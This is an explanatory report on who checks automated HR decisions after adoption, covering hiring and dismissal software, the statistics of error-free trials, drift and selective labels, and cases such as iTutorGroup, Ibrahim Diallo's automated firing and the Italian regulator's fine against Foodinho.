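# Human Oversight of Automated HR Decisions After Adoption: Who Is Responsible for Checking Them

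## What are automated HR decisions, and what is there to check?

An automated HR decision is one that software makes about a job applicant or worker, or that a person makes based mainly on the software's score, ranking or recommendation. Employers use such software to screen applications, score interviews, schedule shifts, rate performance and select workers for discipline or dismissal. Many buy it from an outside vendor.

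Problems tend to start after the purchase. An employer tries a tool on a few vacancies or in one department. Managers check the results closely, like them, and extend the tool to the rest of the organisation. The people who ran the trial then return to their other work, and nobody is assigned to check the decisions the tool continues to make every day. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, surveyed about 1,900 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (its methodology note gives 1,722), and 56% said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments. The question was about benefits such as productivity and cost savings, not wrong decisions, but an employer that does not measure a tool's benefits is probably not counting the good applicants it lost either.

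### What the software does

In hiring, employers mostly use the software early, before an applicant has met anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to over 30 employers about this between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describes programs that score and rank CVs, games and psychometric tests that measure skills or "fit", and programs that score interview answers from a transcript. Some tools rate the language and tone of a candidate's speech to predict personality. Employers also use "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, to filter people out at the start. The ICO does not count the result of a kill question as a decision, since the software only applies a fixed rule.

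Automated systems have more uses once a person has been hired. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen, including allocating schedules and tasks, timing work, tracking location, setting targets, rewarding good performance and sanctioning poor performance. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that an employer can also let a performance-ranking model determine who goes on a layoff list.

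Mistakes in these uses have different consequences. A worker assigned a bad shift can often raise it with a supervisor that week. A rejected applicant gets a form letter and has nothing to compare it with, and a dismissed worker loses an income.

### How common it is

Published figures differ widely, mostly because the pollsters counted different things.

The figures on scheduling are fairly solid. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, reports a nationally representative survey of 1,273 US workers that he ran through the polling firm YouGov in 2024. Automated systems set the schedules of 34% and the tasks of 32%, at least in part, and 40% had one or the other. The shares are lower in the EU, where the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that algorithmic systems allocate the schedules of 24% of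 workers and the tasks of 21% (*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU*, 2025). Its researchers report in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* that the survey had 70,316 respondents across all member states.

According to an article in the National Law Review, about four in ten US workers get schedules or assignments from systems that also screen, rank, discipline and dismiss them. This is probably a stronger version of Hertel-Fernandez's 40% figure for the US, which covers only schedules and tasks.

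The OECD surveyed over 6,000 managers in six countries, rather than workers, and got much higher numbers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But a firm counts if it has just one of the fifteen tools, and the OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock could qualify. For uses with more serious consequences, the OECD puts adoption across all six countries at 14% for software that sanctions poor performance and 23% for software that rewards good performance, though it describes US firms as heavy users of every type.

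Estimates for hiring vary even more. SHRM's respondents reported AI in 39% of HR functions and in recruiting at 27% of organisations. Among organisations with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier source's estimate that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Both this estimate and SHRM's may be right, because a keyword filter is an algorithm but few HR professionals would call it AI.

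The best available numbers on layoffs and firings come from a commercial poll, *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*. ResumeTemplates.com, a résumé-template company, surveyed 1,000 US managers in July 2026. The headline is misleading because the poll included only managers at firms with more than 500 employees who already used AI in decisions about their own staff. Of these managers, 59% used it to help decide layoffs, 58% used it to help decide firings, and 43% had at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. The poll does not show how common these practices are among managers in general.

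Polls disagree widely on whether AI rejects applicants without human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a poll in which 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) covers another, in which 65% said AI rejects applicants before a human has reviewed them. The tenfold gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than what employers do, and neither number deserves much weight.

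### One application, step by step

Bommasani and colleagues had access to the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose clients sent applicants to play a set of online games. They describe what happened between the games and the outcome.

An applicant plays 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks, and the software records features of the play. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 people who already do the job for that employer from random profiles in the pymetrics database. The model then scores the new applicant's record from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 yields "recommend" and a score below it yields "do not recommend", though some employers see red, yellow and green or five bands instead. Someone at the employer then decides whom to interview, and typically rejects the applicants without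 a recommendation.

Errors can occur at each of these steps, and the later steps tend to hide them. Suppose an applicant's internet connection lags halfway through a game. The recorded features are inaccurate, the score comes out at 0.46, and the recruiter sees a red label with no sign of the bad connection. Pymetrics also stored the features and reused them if the applicant applied for another position on its platform within 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone several times.

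The model may also be wrong even when the record is sound. A model trained this way scores how closely applicants resemble the employer's current staff, which may not reflect how good they would be at the job. The threshold is also a choice. Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same score, but the recruiter's screen shows opposite results for them.

### The applicants nobody looks at

The average position in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications. At three minutes each, one person would need 120 hours to read them, or about three working weeks. Bommasani and colleagues consider a full manual review infeasible at that volume and treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. In these records, 41.8% of applications received that result, or about 1,000 per position.

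The ICO describes similar numbers at a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Low-ranked candidates can be overlooked in smaller pools too. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. The manager reads the "green" candidates first, gets to some of the "amber" ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Although a human nominally reviewed everyone, the ICO calls the red rejections rubber-stamping and classes them as solely automated decisions. An article on AI hiring tools in the National Law Review similarly concludes that if a tool ranks the candidates and the reviewer cannot get through all the résumés, the tool's ranking has in effect determined who is eligible.

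So a reviewer who works down from the top of a ranked list can catch only one kind of mistake. A weak candidate with a high score will come to light, at the latest in the interview. A strong candidate with a low score will not, because no one opens the file. In the ResumeTemplates.com poll 91% of managers said they would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but a manager has to look at a recommendation before disagreeing with it. (Looking may not be enough either, given automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking.)

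A low rank does not always rule an applicant out. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools, in which applicants in the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. It is hard to say how often employers skip the bottom of the list altogether. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, but it bases this on voluntary conversations, not an audit. Employers with something to hide had good reason not to take part, so the ICO may have spoken to the more careful ones.

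### Three ways of checking

In a case review, a person examines one decision about one applicant or worker. For example, productivity software might log a warehouse worker as idle and recommend dismissing her because her scanner was broken for two shifts. A reviewer who asked her supervisor would quickly learn about the scanner. Nobody would find the error in company-wide figures, because one wrong dismissal among several hundred barely changes the averages.

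A tool might recommend 300 of 500 male applicants (60%) and 180 of 400 female applicants (45%). This gap appears only in the totals. Any one rejected woman's file will look unremarkable, since the tool also rejected many men with similar records. Employers look for such gaps with a bias audit, a periodic test of whether a tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. The auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio, here 45/60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

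An auditor also needs enough cases. If the tool had recommended 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues, following the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, therefore count a gap only if it is also statistically significant, with a test statistic of at least 1.96. The statistic is about 4.5 in the larger example and about 0.9 in the smaller one. Pooling all of a tool's vacancies gives an auditor more cases but can hide gaps in single jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found with pymetrics.

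A hiring tool can pass a bias audit even if it is useless. For example, software that picked applicants at random would tend to select every group at the same rate, and so would pass.

System monitoring is broader and continuous. The employer tracks the tool's decisions as a whole, looking for errors, changes and unequal results. Monitoring would reveal, for example, if the share of applicants with a recommendation jumped from 58% to 75% the week after a software update. Such a jump may be a sign of drift, a change in the people, the job or the software that makes earlier test results a poor guide. Monitoring would also reveal if the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, fell to zero. It can include the same comparison between groups that auditors make, done more often. The ICO expects employers to run monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator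 calls for review of automated recruitment*, though only a few of the employers it spoke to regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. When the totals look wrong, someone still has to go back to the files to find the people the tool treated wrongly.

### Who is responsible, and in what sense

The vendor builds or sells the tool and knows most about the model. In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is usually the vendor, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the tool, here the employer. The employer knows who later got the job, who left and who complained. An executive at the employer approves the purchase and decides whether anyone gets time to check the results, while the reviewer, often a recruiter or line manager, sees the individual case. The affected applicant or worker may know the one fact that would correct the mistake, like the broken scanner, but usually never sees how the software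 shaped the decision.

People who argue about which of them is responsible often mean different things by the word. Responsibility can mean having the task of checking. In SHRM's survey, 37% of HR professionals said that legal and compliance staff lead AI governance and oversight in their organisation, but a department can be in charge of the policy without anyone in it ever opening a rejected application. Responsibility can also mean having to explain the result. Under a California law signed in September 2026, from July 2027 an employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss someone will have to describe the data behind the decision if the worker asks.

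Responsibility can also mean legal liability. According to Legal 500's summary of US federal discrimination law, employers are liable for discriminatory decisions whether a human or an automated system makes them. Liability therefore does not depend on whether the employer assigned anyone to check the decisions. A recruiter may check them, an HR officer may explain them and the company may pay the damages, or the company may have to pay when nobody had the job of checking or explaining. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use these tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, narrowly the most common complaint.

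## What does a successful trial prove about later decisions?

In an invented example, an employer tries out a tool that screens job applications. Its recruiters check 200 of the tool's recommendations and find none wrong, so the employer adopts the tool for all its vacancies, which attract 12,000 applications a year. Even if nothing changes after the trial, its result is compatible with up to about 180 wrong decisions a year.

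### What 200 clean cases rule out

Suppose the tool gets a share p of its recommendations wrong. Each recommendation then has a 1 − p chance of being right, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.5%, the chance of 200 right recommendations in a row is 37%, so a tool that makes 60 mistakes a year would pass this trial more than a third of the time. The chance falls to 13% if p is 1% and to about 5% if p is 1.5%.

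By convention, statisticians rule out an error rate if it would produce an error-free trial less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound. For a trial of n cases with no errors, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 cases, this is 1.49%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for early medical studies, in which researchers may see no bad reactions simply because they have treated so few patients.

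The equation can be solved approximately without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to doctors who read reports of operations without complications, provided n is above 30. Here, 3/200 is 1.5%, and 1.5% of 12,000 is 180.

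The 180 wrong decisions a year are a ceiling. The tool may make far fewer, but the employer can't tell from the trial. To lower the ceiling to 12 a year (0.1%), the recruiters would have to check about 3,000 recommendations without finding a mistake. If they had found one mistake among the 200, the ceiling would have been about 280.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble the later ones, and that the people checking would recognise every mistake. Independence is doubtful in hiring because mistakes come in clusters. If someone enters the wrong qualification for a vacancy, the tool may misjudge dozens of applicants for that vacancy and nobody else. An employer that drew its 200 cases from four vacancies has tested only four set-ups, so it has learned less about other set-ups than it would have from 200 independent cases.

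Suppose the recruiters would notice only half of the mistakes. The 1.5% then applies only to the mistakes they would notice, and the upper limit on all mistakes doubles to about 360 a year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods article for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it covered and how long it followed them before accepting that "no serious adverse effects were seen".

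It is also unclear what counts as a mistake in a trial. A recruiter who checks a recommendation usually compares it with her own opinion of the file, so a clean trial may only show that the tool and the recruiter agree. Similarly, Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, argues that when software scores interviews consistently, this does not show that the candidate's answer justifies the recommendation. For example, a candidate who never mentions handling a complaint may still handle complaints well.

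Alsayed's experiment also shows how an error count can make a tool look better than it is. The experiment used interview answers written by a language model and compared several scoring methods with reference judgments made with AI assistance. In the final test of 216 answers, a plain scoring method disagreed with the reference in only 1.95% of its recommendations, but it made recommendations for just 71% of the answers and deferred the rest. A method that also weighed the evidence in each answer disagreed in 4.5% of its recommendations and covered 93% of the answers. Because the answers were artificial and there was no human reference, these percentages don't show how the methods would perform in real hiring. But employers that count mistakes only in the cases a tool decided should also check how many cases it left undecided.

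### Small groups

The bound is much weaker for a small group within the trial. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants were over 55, and the recruiters found no mistakes about them either. This group is too small for the 3/n rule, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13.9%.

If a tenth of later applicants are also over 55, that is 1,200 people a year, and the trial is compatible with about 167 wrong decisions about them. The upper bound for all 12,000 applicants was 180, so the tool could make nearly all its mistakes about people over 55 and still have passed. If the trial had included only five people over 55, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would have been 45%. An employer that wants to know whether the tool treats groups equally needs a bias audit with many more cases.

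### What changes after the trial

So far the calculation has assumed that the 12,000 later applications resemble those in the trial. Drift makes them different, and it can start with a change in who applies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a résumé screener that treats groups acceptably at 1,000 applications a month but unequally at 10,000, during a hiring surge. It also gives the examples of technology layoffs and the university calendar, which change who is looking for work. These are illustrations, not measured effects. An employer that ran its trial in a quiet March would have no results for the graduates who apply in September.

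The job can also change. A call centre might hand its simple queries to a chatbot, leaving staff with the long, angry calls, while its hiring tool keeps favouring people who type fast. The vendor might also update the model, in which case the 200 clean cases came from software the employer no longer uses.

The employer may also change the threshold. Recruiters with too many candidates might raise it from 0.5 to 0.7. The tool would then reject everyone who scores between the two, although it recommended such people in the trial, and nobody would have checked whether these rejections are right. A manager might also use the hiring scores to decide whom to promote or lay off. The trial included no decisions of that kind, so n is zero and there is no upper bound.

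Several of these changes can happen in the same month. An employer whose results become less equal cannot tell whether a change in the applicants or the vendor's update caused it, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. Case reviews are unlikely to reveal drift, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the job of detecting it to system monitoring.

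### When applicants got a writing tool

Applicants' use of AI produced a well-documented example of drift. Freelancer.com is a site where employers hire people for short online jobs. On April 19, 2023, without notice, it gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job post. Employers could not see which applicants had used it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after. It scored each letter by how closely its keywords matched those of the job post. Before the launch, a closer match predicted a callback, in which the employer contacted the applicant for a private conversation. After the launch, the correlation between match and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between match and job offers became negative. The decline appeared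 in the first month.

The button produced only about 17% of letters, but the correlation also fell for letters written without it, probably because employers could not tell the two kinds apart. People who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the button, so a well-tailored letter distinguished its writer less than before.

A callback shows what an employer thought of an applicant, and the employer may be wrong. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data on coding jobs from the same site, including whether the hired worker finished the job. Before language models came into wide use, workers who put more effort into their applications wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to complete the work. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Employers also valued tailoring less. Making an application one standard deviation more tailored had helped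 an applicant as much as cutting the asking price by $26, but later it helped only as much as a cut of about $15.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The harm in the real market may have been smaller. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the launch, but employers paid more attention to applicants' reputation scores from past work.

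Neither paper tested a screening tool. But if an employer had tested cover-letter scoring software in March 2023, the results would probably have been out of date by the end of May, even with no change to the software. Human employers responded by giving the letters less weight, but a fixed scoring model would have kept giving them the same weight until someone retrained it.

Some hiring tests do stay accurate over time. In *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990) found that a questionnaire about people's background, habits and working style predicted the performance ratings of supervisors across organisations, and that the relationship was stable over time. Many researchers had believed that such questionnaires work only in the organisation that developed them, and some thought that changes in the job would make them less accurate. The developers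 of this questionnaire had tried the questions on over 10,000 supervisors in 39 organisations and kept only those that predicted performance throughout. Rothstein and colleagues then tested it on about 11,000 other supervisors.

The difference may be due to how broadly the developers tested the questions. Pymetrics, by comparison, could train a client's model on as few as 50 of the client's current staff. The supervisors also already had their jobs and had no chatbot to help them answer. So the result is good evidence that a carefully built test can last, but weaker evidence that it will when applicants have new ways to improve their answers.

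### The applicants whose results never come in

An employer cannot reliably detect a decline in the tool's performance by tracking only its new hires, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the tool rejects 5,000 of 12,000 applicants, the employer hires 150 of the others, and 135 of them, or 90%, do well. If 90% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool has added little. If only 30% would have, it has helped a great deal. The employer's records would look the same in both cases.

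Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) faced it in *Hiring as Exploration*, a study of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters, working without an algorithm, rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés, so about 84,000 applications have no result. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would have chosen better people to interview, but they could see what happened only to the applicants the recruiters chose.

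They dealt with this problem in several ways. One was to assume that applicants who weren't interviewed would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar records. On that assumption, the company would have hired 32% of the people picked by a conventional model, compared with 10% of those the recruiters picked. Another was to compare strict recruiters with lenient ones, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If the strict recruiters had been good at spotting weak candidates, the people they let through should have done better in the interviews, but they did no better.

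Both methods work only if some applicants of each kind got through. A fixed cut-off can prevent that. If a tool rejects everyone who scores below 0.5, there are no results for applicants who score 0.4, and the employer would have to test or admit some of them on purpose to get any. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of workers, so even their results mostly show whom the company wanted to hire.

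Retraining the tool on its own hires does not show how rejected applicants would have performed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a mathematical paper about models that influence the people they judge, includes an example in which the decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and everyone accepted succeeds. The new data therefore contain only successes and no information about the people turned away.

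The missing results can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a manager demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, and so hires only a few Black applicants, who are unusually strong. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), the more biased the manager was, the more productive a model trained on these hires' performance would predict Black applicants to be. A model trained to imitate the manager's choices would presumably copy the bias instead.

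Dismissals have the same gap, since an employer never learns how a dismissed worker would have performed the following year. Scheduling mostly avoids this problem, because if a tool puts too few people on the Saturday shift, the manager finds out that day.

### Reviewers who know it is a trial

Recruiters are also likely to check more carefully during a trial than they will later. They know that someone will look at their results, their manager has asked them to look for mistakes, and they have the time. At three minutes a file, 200 files take 10 hours to check, and a year's 12,000 files would take 600 hours.

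What a successful trial proves depends on whether the employer counted errors in the tool's recommendations or in the final decisions. Suppose the tool got 4 of the 200 recommendations wrong, and recruiters corrected all four before anyone recorded the outcome. The final decisions would contain no mistakes, even though the tool had a 2% error rate. At that rate, it would make 240 wrong recommendations in a year of 12,000. If the recruiters became less attentive and caught only half, 120 applicants would get the wrong decision. An employer can measure both kinds of error by recording each recommendation before a recruiter changes it and counting errors in the recommendations separately from errors in the final decisions.

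### What a trial is good for

A trial is a good way to catch bad tools. If recruiters could recognise its mistakes, a tool that got 5% of applications wrong would have less than a one in 25,000 chance of passing 200 independent checks without a mistake. Even a small trial may reveal that the software garbles résumés with two columns, or that recruiters misunderstand the colour labels. Such problems do much less damage if they are found before the tool has processed a year of applications.

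Medical researchers treat a successful pilot study as a reason to do a larger one. Carter and Woolson give the example of treatments meant to protect the hearing of chemotherapy patients, up to 31% of whom otherwise lose hearing permanently. If seven patients take such a treatment and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate of loss with the treatment is below 31%. That justifies more testing, but a hospital would not give the treatment to everyone based on seven patients. An employer that goes straight from a trial of 200 applications to 12,000 a year has skipped the larger study, unless it keeps checking a sample after adoption.

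The trial also gives the employer a baseline for those later checks, if someone records the software version, the threshold, the vacancies and the share of applicants recommended. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends comparing current results with such a baseline and repeating the audit whenever the vendor updates the system, the job requirements or threshold change, or the applicant pool shifts substantially. After such a change, the employer should not rely on the old 1.5% bound until it has checked new cases.

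## How does checking stop after adoption, and what follows?

Employers seldom publish what they check after a trial ends. The evidence on why they stop checking comes from surveys, regulators' investigations and workers' accounts. Several of the usual explanations are inferences about how organisations work.

### Why the checking stops

When a trial ends, the people who know the tool's weaknesses move on and stop looking at its results. This is an inference, but one company is known to have planned a later check and missed it. Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, used facial recognition to confirm that the person making deliveries was the account holder. According to the *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, a formal decision by Italy's data protection authority (the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali), Foodinho assessed the software's risks in October 2020 and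 planned to update the assessment after three months. In July 2022 it suspended the software because bugs could block riders wrongly. It did not update the assessment until February 2024, when it was already under investigation. It was more careful when it relaunched the software in 2023, trying it on 3% of riders and then about a third before extending it to everyone.

It may also be nobody's job to keep checking. IT keeps the tool running, HR uses its results, the legal department holds the contract, and each can assume that one of the others is checking. We can only guess how common this is, but something like it happened at Foodinho. In July 2023 inspectors found that the app stored a "rating" for every rider in Italy, separate from the performance score that the company used. Foodinho's representatives did not know what the rating meant. It was left over from an earlier version of the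 app, and since 2021 the system had given every Italian rider the same value, 4.5. The identical ratings probably harmed no one, but the company had not noticed that its software was scoring its workers twice. Foodinho also told the authority that its outside call centres only signed riders up and gave them live support, but its own records showed that call-centre staff had deactivated many riders' accounts. The documents it provided contained no instructions for doing so.

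Employers may leave no time for checking because they expect the tool to save all the time spent reading files. In the earlier example of 12,000 applications a year, reading every file takes 600 hours, and the business case for the tool may count all 600 as saved. Checking a random 5% of the files would take 30 hours, but someone would have to ask for those hours after promising that the tool would free them. This is also an inference from arithmetic and incentives, and only employers' budget papers could confirm it.

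An employer may accept the vendor's assurances instead of running its own tests. The vendor has usually tested the tool, but perhaps on other employers' applicants or on an earlier version. For most employers, this reliance on the vendor is again an inference. Foodinho comes close to a documented case, although its supplier was its own Spanish parent company. Inspectors asked about two reasons listed in the system for deactivating a rider: bad ratings and too many "reassignments" (orders the rider refused or cancelled). Foodinho replied that the platform was a standard tool for the whole group and that nobody used these two reasons in Italy. The Garante then found Italian records in which operators had given reassignments as the reason.

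Complaints could make up for some of the missing checks, but rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain. Some sue anyway, as Derek Mobley did with the vendor Workday, but most probably never find out whether software rejected them. Even workers who can see their scores may struggle to challenge them. Foodinho's riders could see how many customers had given them a thumbs down, but not which customers or for which orders, so they had little to base an objection on.

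### What managers told the OECD

The OECD's survey of managers is the broadest evidence that firms leave responsibility unclear. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports that of 6,047 mid-level managers interviewed by telephone in the six countries, 64% had at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy. Their concerns included unclear accountability (28%), difficulty following the tools' logic (27%) and inadequate protection of workers' health (27%).

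Mid-level managers are a good group to ask because they often receive a tool's recommendations and are the people who should question them. They have little basis for rejecting a recommendation if they can't follow the reasons for it, and less reason to look for mistakes if they don't know who is accountable for them.

But these figures measure managers' perceptions, not how much checking takes place. A manager may know exactly who is accountable at a firm where nobody checks anything, or be confused at a firm with a diligent audit team. In the same survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their decisions. This is compatible with the complaints, because managers can see that decisions have become faster and more consistent, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

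The number of tools may make the problem worse. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers said their firms had ten or more of the fifteen tools in the survey, while European firms most often had three to five. If each tool needs someone to check it, a typical US firm has at least ten checking jobs to assign, or fewer if several tools are functions of one system.

### iTutorGroup's age limit

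iTutorGroup, a Shanghai-based company, hired people in the United States to teach English online from their homes. In 2020, according to the EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC (2023) put the number of qualified US applicants rejected in this way at more than 200. The application form asked for a date of birth. One applicant, Wendy Pincus, was over 55 and received an immediate rejection, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (2023).

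If the allegations are right, the software applied a fixed rule exactly as someone had written it, so a test that only checked whether it followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong. Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI-Related Case* points out that the software may not have used AI at all.

A count of results by age would have exposed the rule at once. The software selected no women of 55 or over, so their selection rate and impact ratio were both zero. Whoever wrote the rule presumably knew about it, but the recruiters may not have if they saw only the applicants who got through. The case is therefore weak evidence that employers forget to check. It is good evidence that an unlawful rule can reject hundreds of people before anyone outside the company can prove it.

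The problem came to light when a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a more recent birth date and got an interview, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*. Nothing else had changed, so the birth date was the obvious explanation. The company could have run the same test in a few minutes with two seeded test cases, which are made-up applications with a known right answer.

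After failing to settle the matter out of court, the EEOC sued on May 5, 2022, on behalf of Pincus and a class of similar applicants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American cases, dates the decree to September 8, 2023, more than two and a half years after the end of 2020. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000, or about $1,800 for each of 200 applicants. It also had to invite the rejected applicants to reapply, hire an outside trainer and accept five years of EEOC monitoring, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

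### Ibrahim Diallo's dismissal

In Ibrahim Diallo's case, people noticed the error almost immediately but could not reverse it. Diallo, a software developer, described the case in a 2018 blog post, which BusinessCloud's *I was fired by a machine and my bosses couldn’t stop it* (2018) quotes at length. He was eight months into a three-year contract with a company in Los Angeles when his key card stopped working. A guard let him in, and his manager promised to order a new card.

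A recruiter then called to ask whether Diallo had been able to enter the building. When he said yes, the recruiter said there must be some confusion and promised to ask a manager, according to iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing*. The next day, Diallo's card failed at the parking gate, and he had been logged out of the software the company used to assign and track work. His managers kept telling him to come in, but a security guard eventually escorted him out.

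Diallo believed that his previous manager, who had lost his own job, had not renewed the contract in the company's new computer system. The system apparently treated the missing renewal as a dismissal and started a sequence of automatic orders. One disabled his key card, another emailed his name to security as a recently dismissed employee, and others closed his computer accounts over several days. By his account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, nobody could stop the sequence once it had begun or switch the key card back on.

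Diallo returned to work after three weeks and lost his pay for that time. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) reports that he spent those weeks without knowing the reason. A weekly check of dismissals might have found the missing renewal sooner, but his manager and director already knew that he should be working and needed a way to cancel the order. If Diallo was right about the cause, the handover also failed, since nobody took over the task of renewing his contract when the man responsible for it left.

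The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* instead blames simple automation, which had no knowledge of the situation, and argues that real AI could have helped. A more capable system might have flagged the dismissal, since the man's managers were expecting him at work. But it could also have made a less obvious mistake, and then the managers would still have needed a way to overrule it.

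All the news reports retell Diallo's post, so he is the only source for the case, and he did not name the company. He could see which of his accounts stopped working, but he had to guess why.

### Foodinho's riders

The investigation that revealed Foodinho's unused rating began after Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence on October 1, 2022, while delivering an order for the company. Two days later, a manager told an operator to disable his account, as they had done "for the others", to prevent anyone else from using it. The system required a reason and had no entry for a death, so the operator chose "other". It then automatically sent Galassi a message saying the company had deactivated his account because he had broken its terms and conditions.

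Foodinho called this a human error. The Garante disagreed because the system sent the same message whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. The parent company handled these emails, and the operator had not known how the system produced them. Testing the procedure on a rider who had done nothing wrong would have revealed the problem, and the manager's words suggest that other riders' accounts had gone through it before.

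The standard message also misled living riders. It read as final and did not mention any way to respond, although many riders could get their accounts back by sending in a document or answering an accusation. They were told this in a separate email.

Galassi's family made the message public, newspapers reported it, and the authority opened an investigation. Inspectors visited the company three times between December 2022 and July 2023, the last time after a report about the data the app collected. Outside researchers had also been analysing how the app worked. *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the authority's decision as confirming technical findings that the researchers had presented in 2023.

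The inspectors found automated decisions that affected far more people than the message had. The app scored riders on orders delivered, missed shifts, customer ratings and work at peak hours over the previous 28 days. Shifts opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 pm, and riders with higher scores could book first. In Rome and Milan, some shifts filled up every day. A rider with a low score could therefore lose work without anyone at the company having decided that they should.

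The system also blocked accounts automatically, for example when a document expired or a rider had to hand over cash. Staff looked at a block only when the rider responded. In 2022, when 36,545 riders made at least one delivery, Foodinho recorded 53,861 blocks and 6,369 deactivations.

Foodinho maintained that people, not software, made the deactivation decisions, and submitted an expert report to prove it. The Garante found that the experts had studied only records that carried an operator's email address. If the system had deactivated an account on its own, that account could not have appeared in the sample, so the report would have found a human behind every deactivation either way. The experts also argued that the workload was light enough for people to handle. They used a figure of 3,768 deactivations between March 1 and December 20, but the total for the whole year implied nearly 40%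 more per day, and they had left out the blocks. (Courts have faced similar claims of human involvement from Uber and Ola.)

The company said some standardisation was inevitable because it had signed up 120,857 riders in Italy since 2016. That is a reasonable defence of sending standard messages, but a weaker defence of leaving decisions unreviewed. If each review took five minutes, checking all 60,230 blocks and deactivations would take about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees.

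The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and ordered it to give riders a way to reach a person and contest decisions. To counter automation bias, the company also had to train its staff and let them ignore the algorithm's output. It had to start checking the accuracy of its algorithms' results within 60 days, finish within another 90, and set up periodic checks after that. Researchers have also tested for automation bias in experiments on reviewers.

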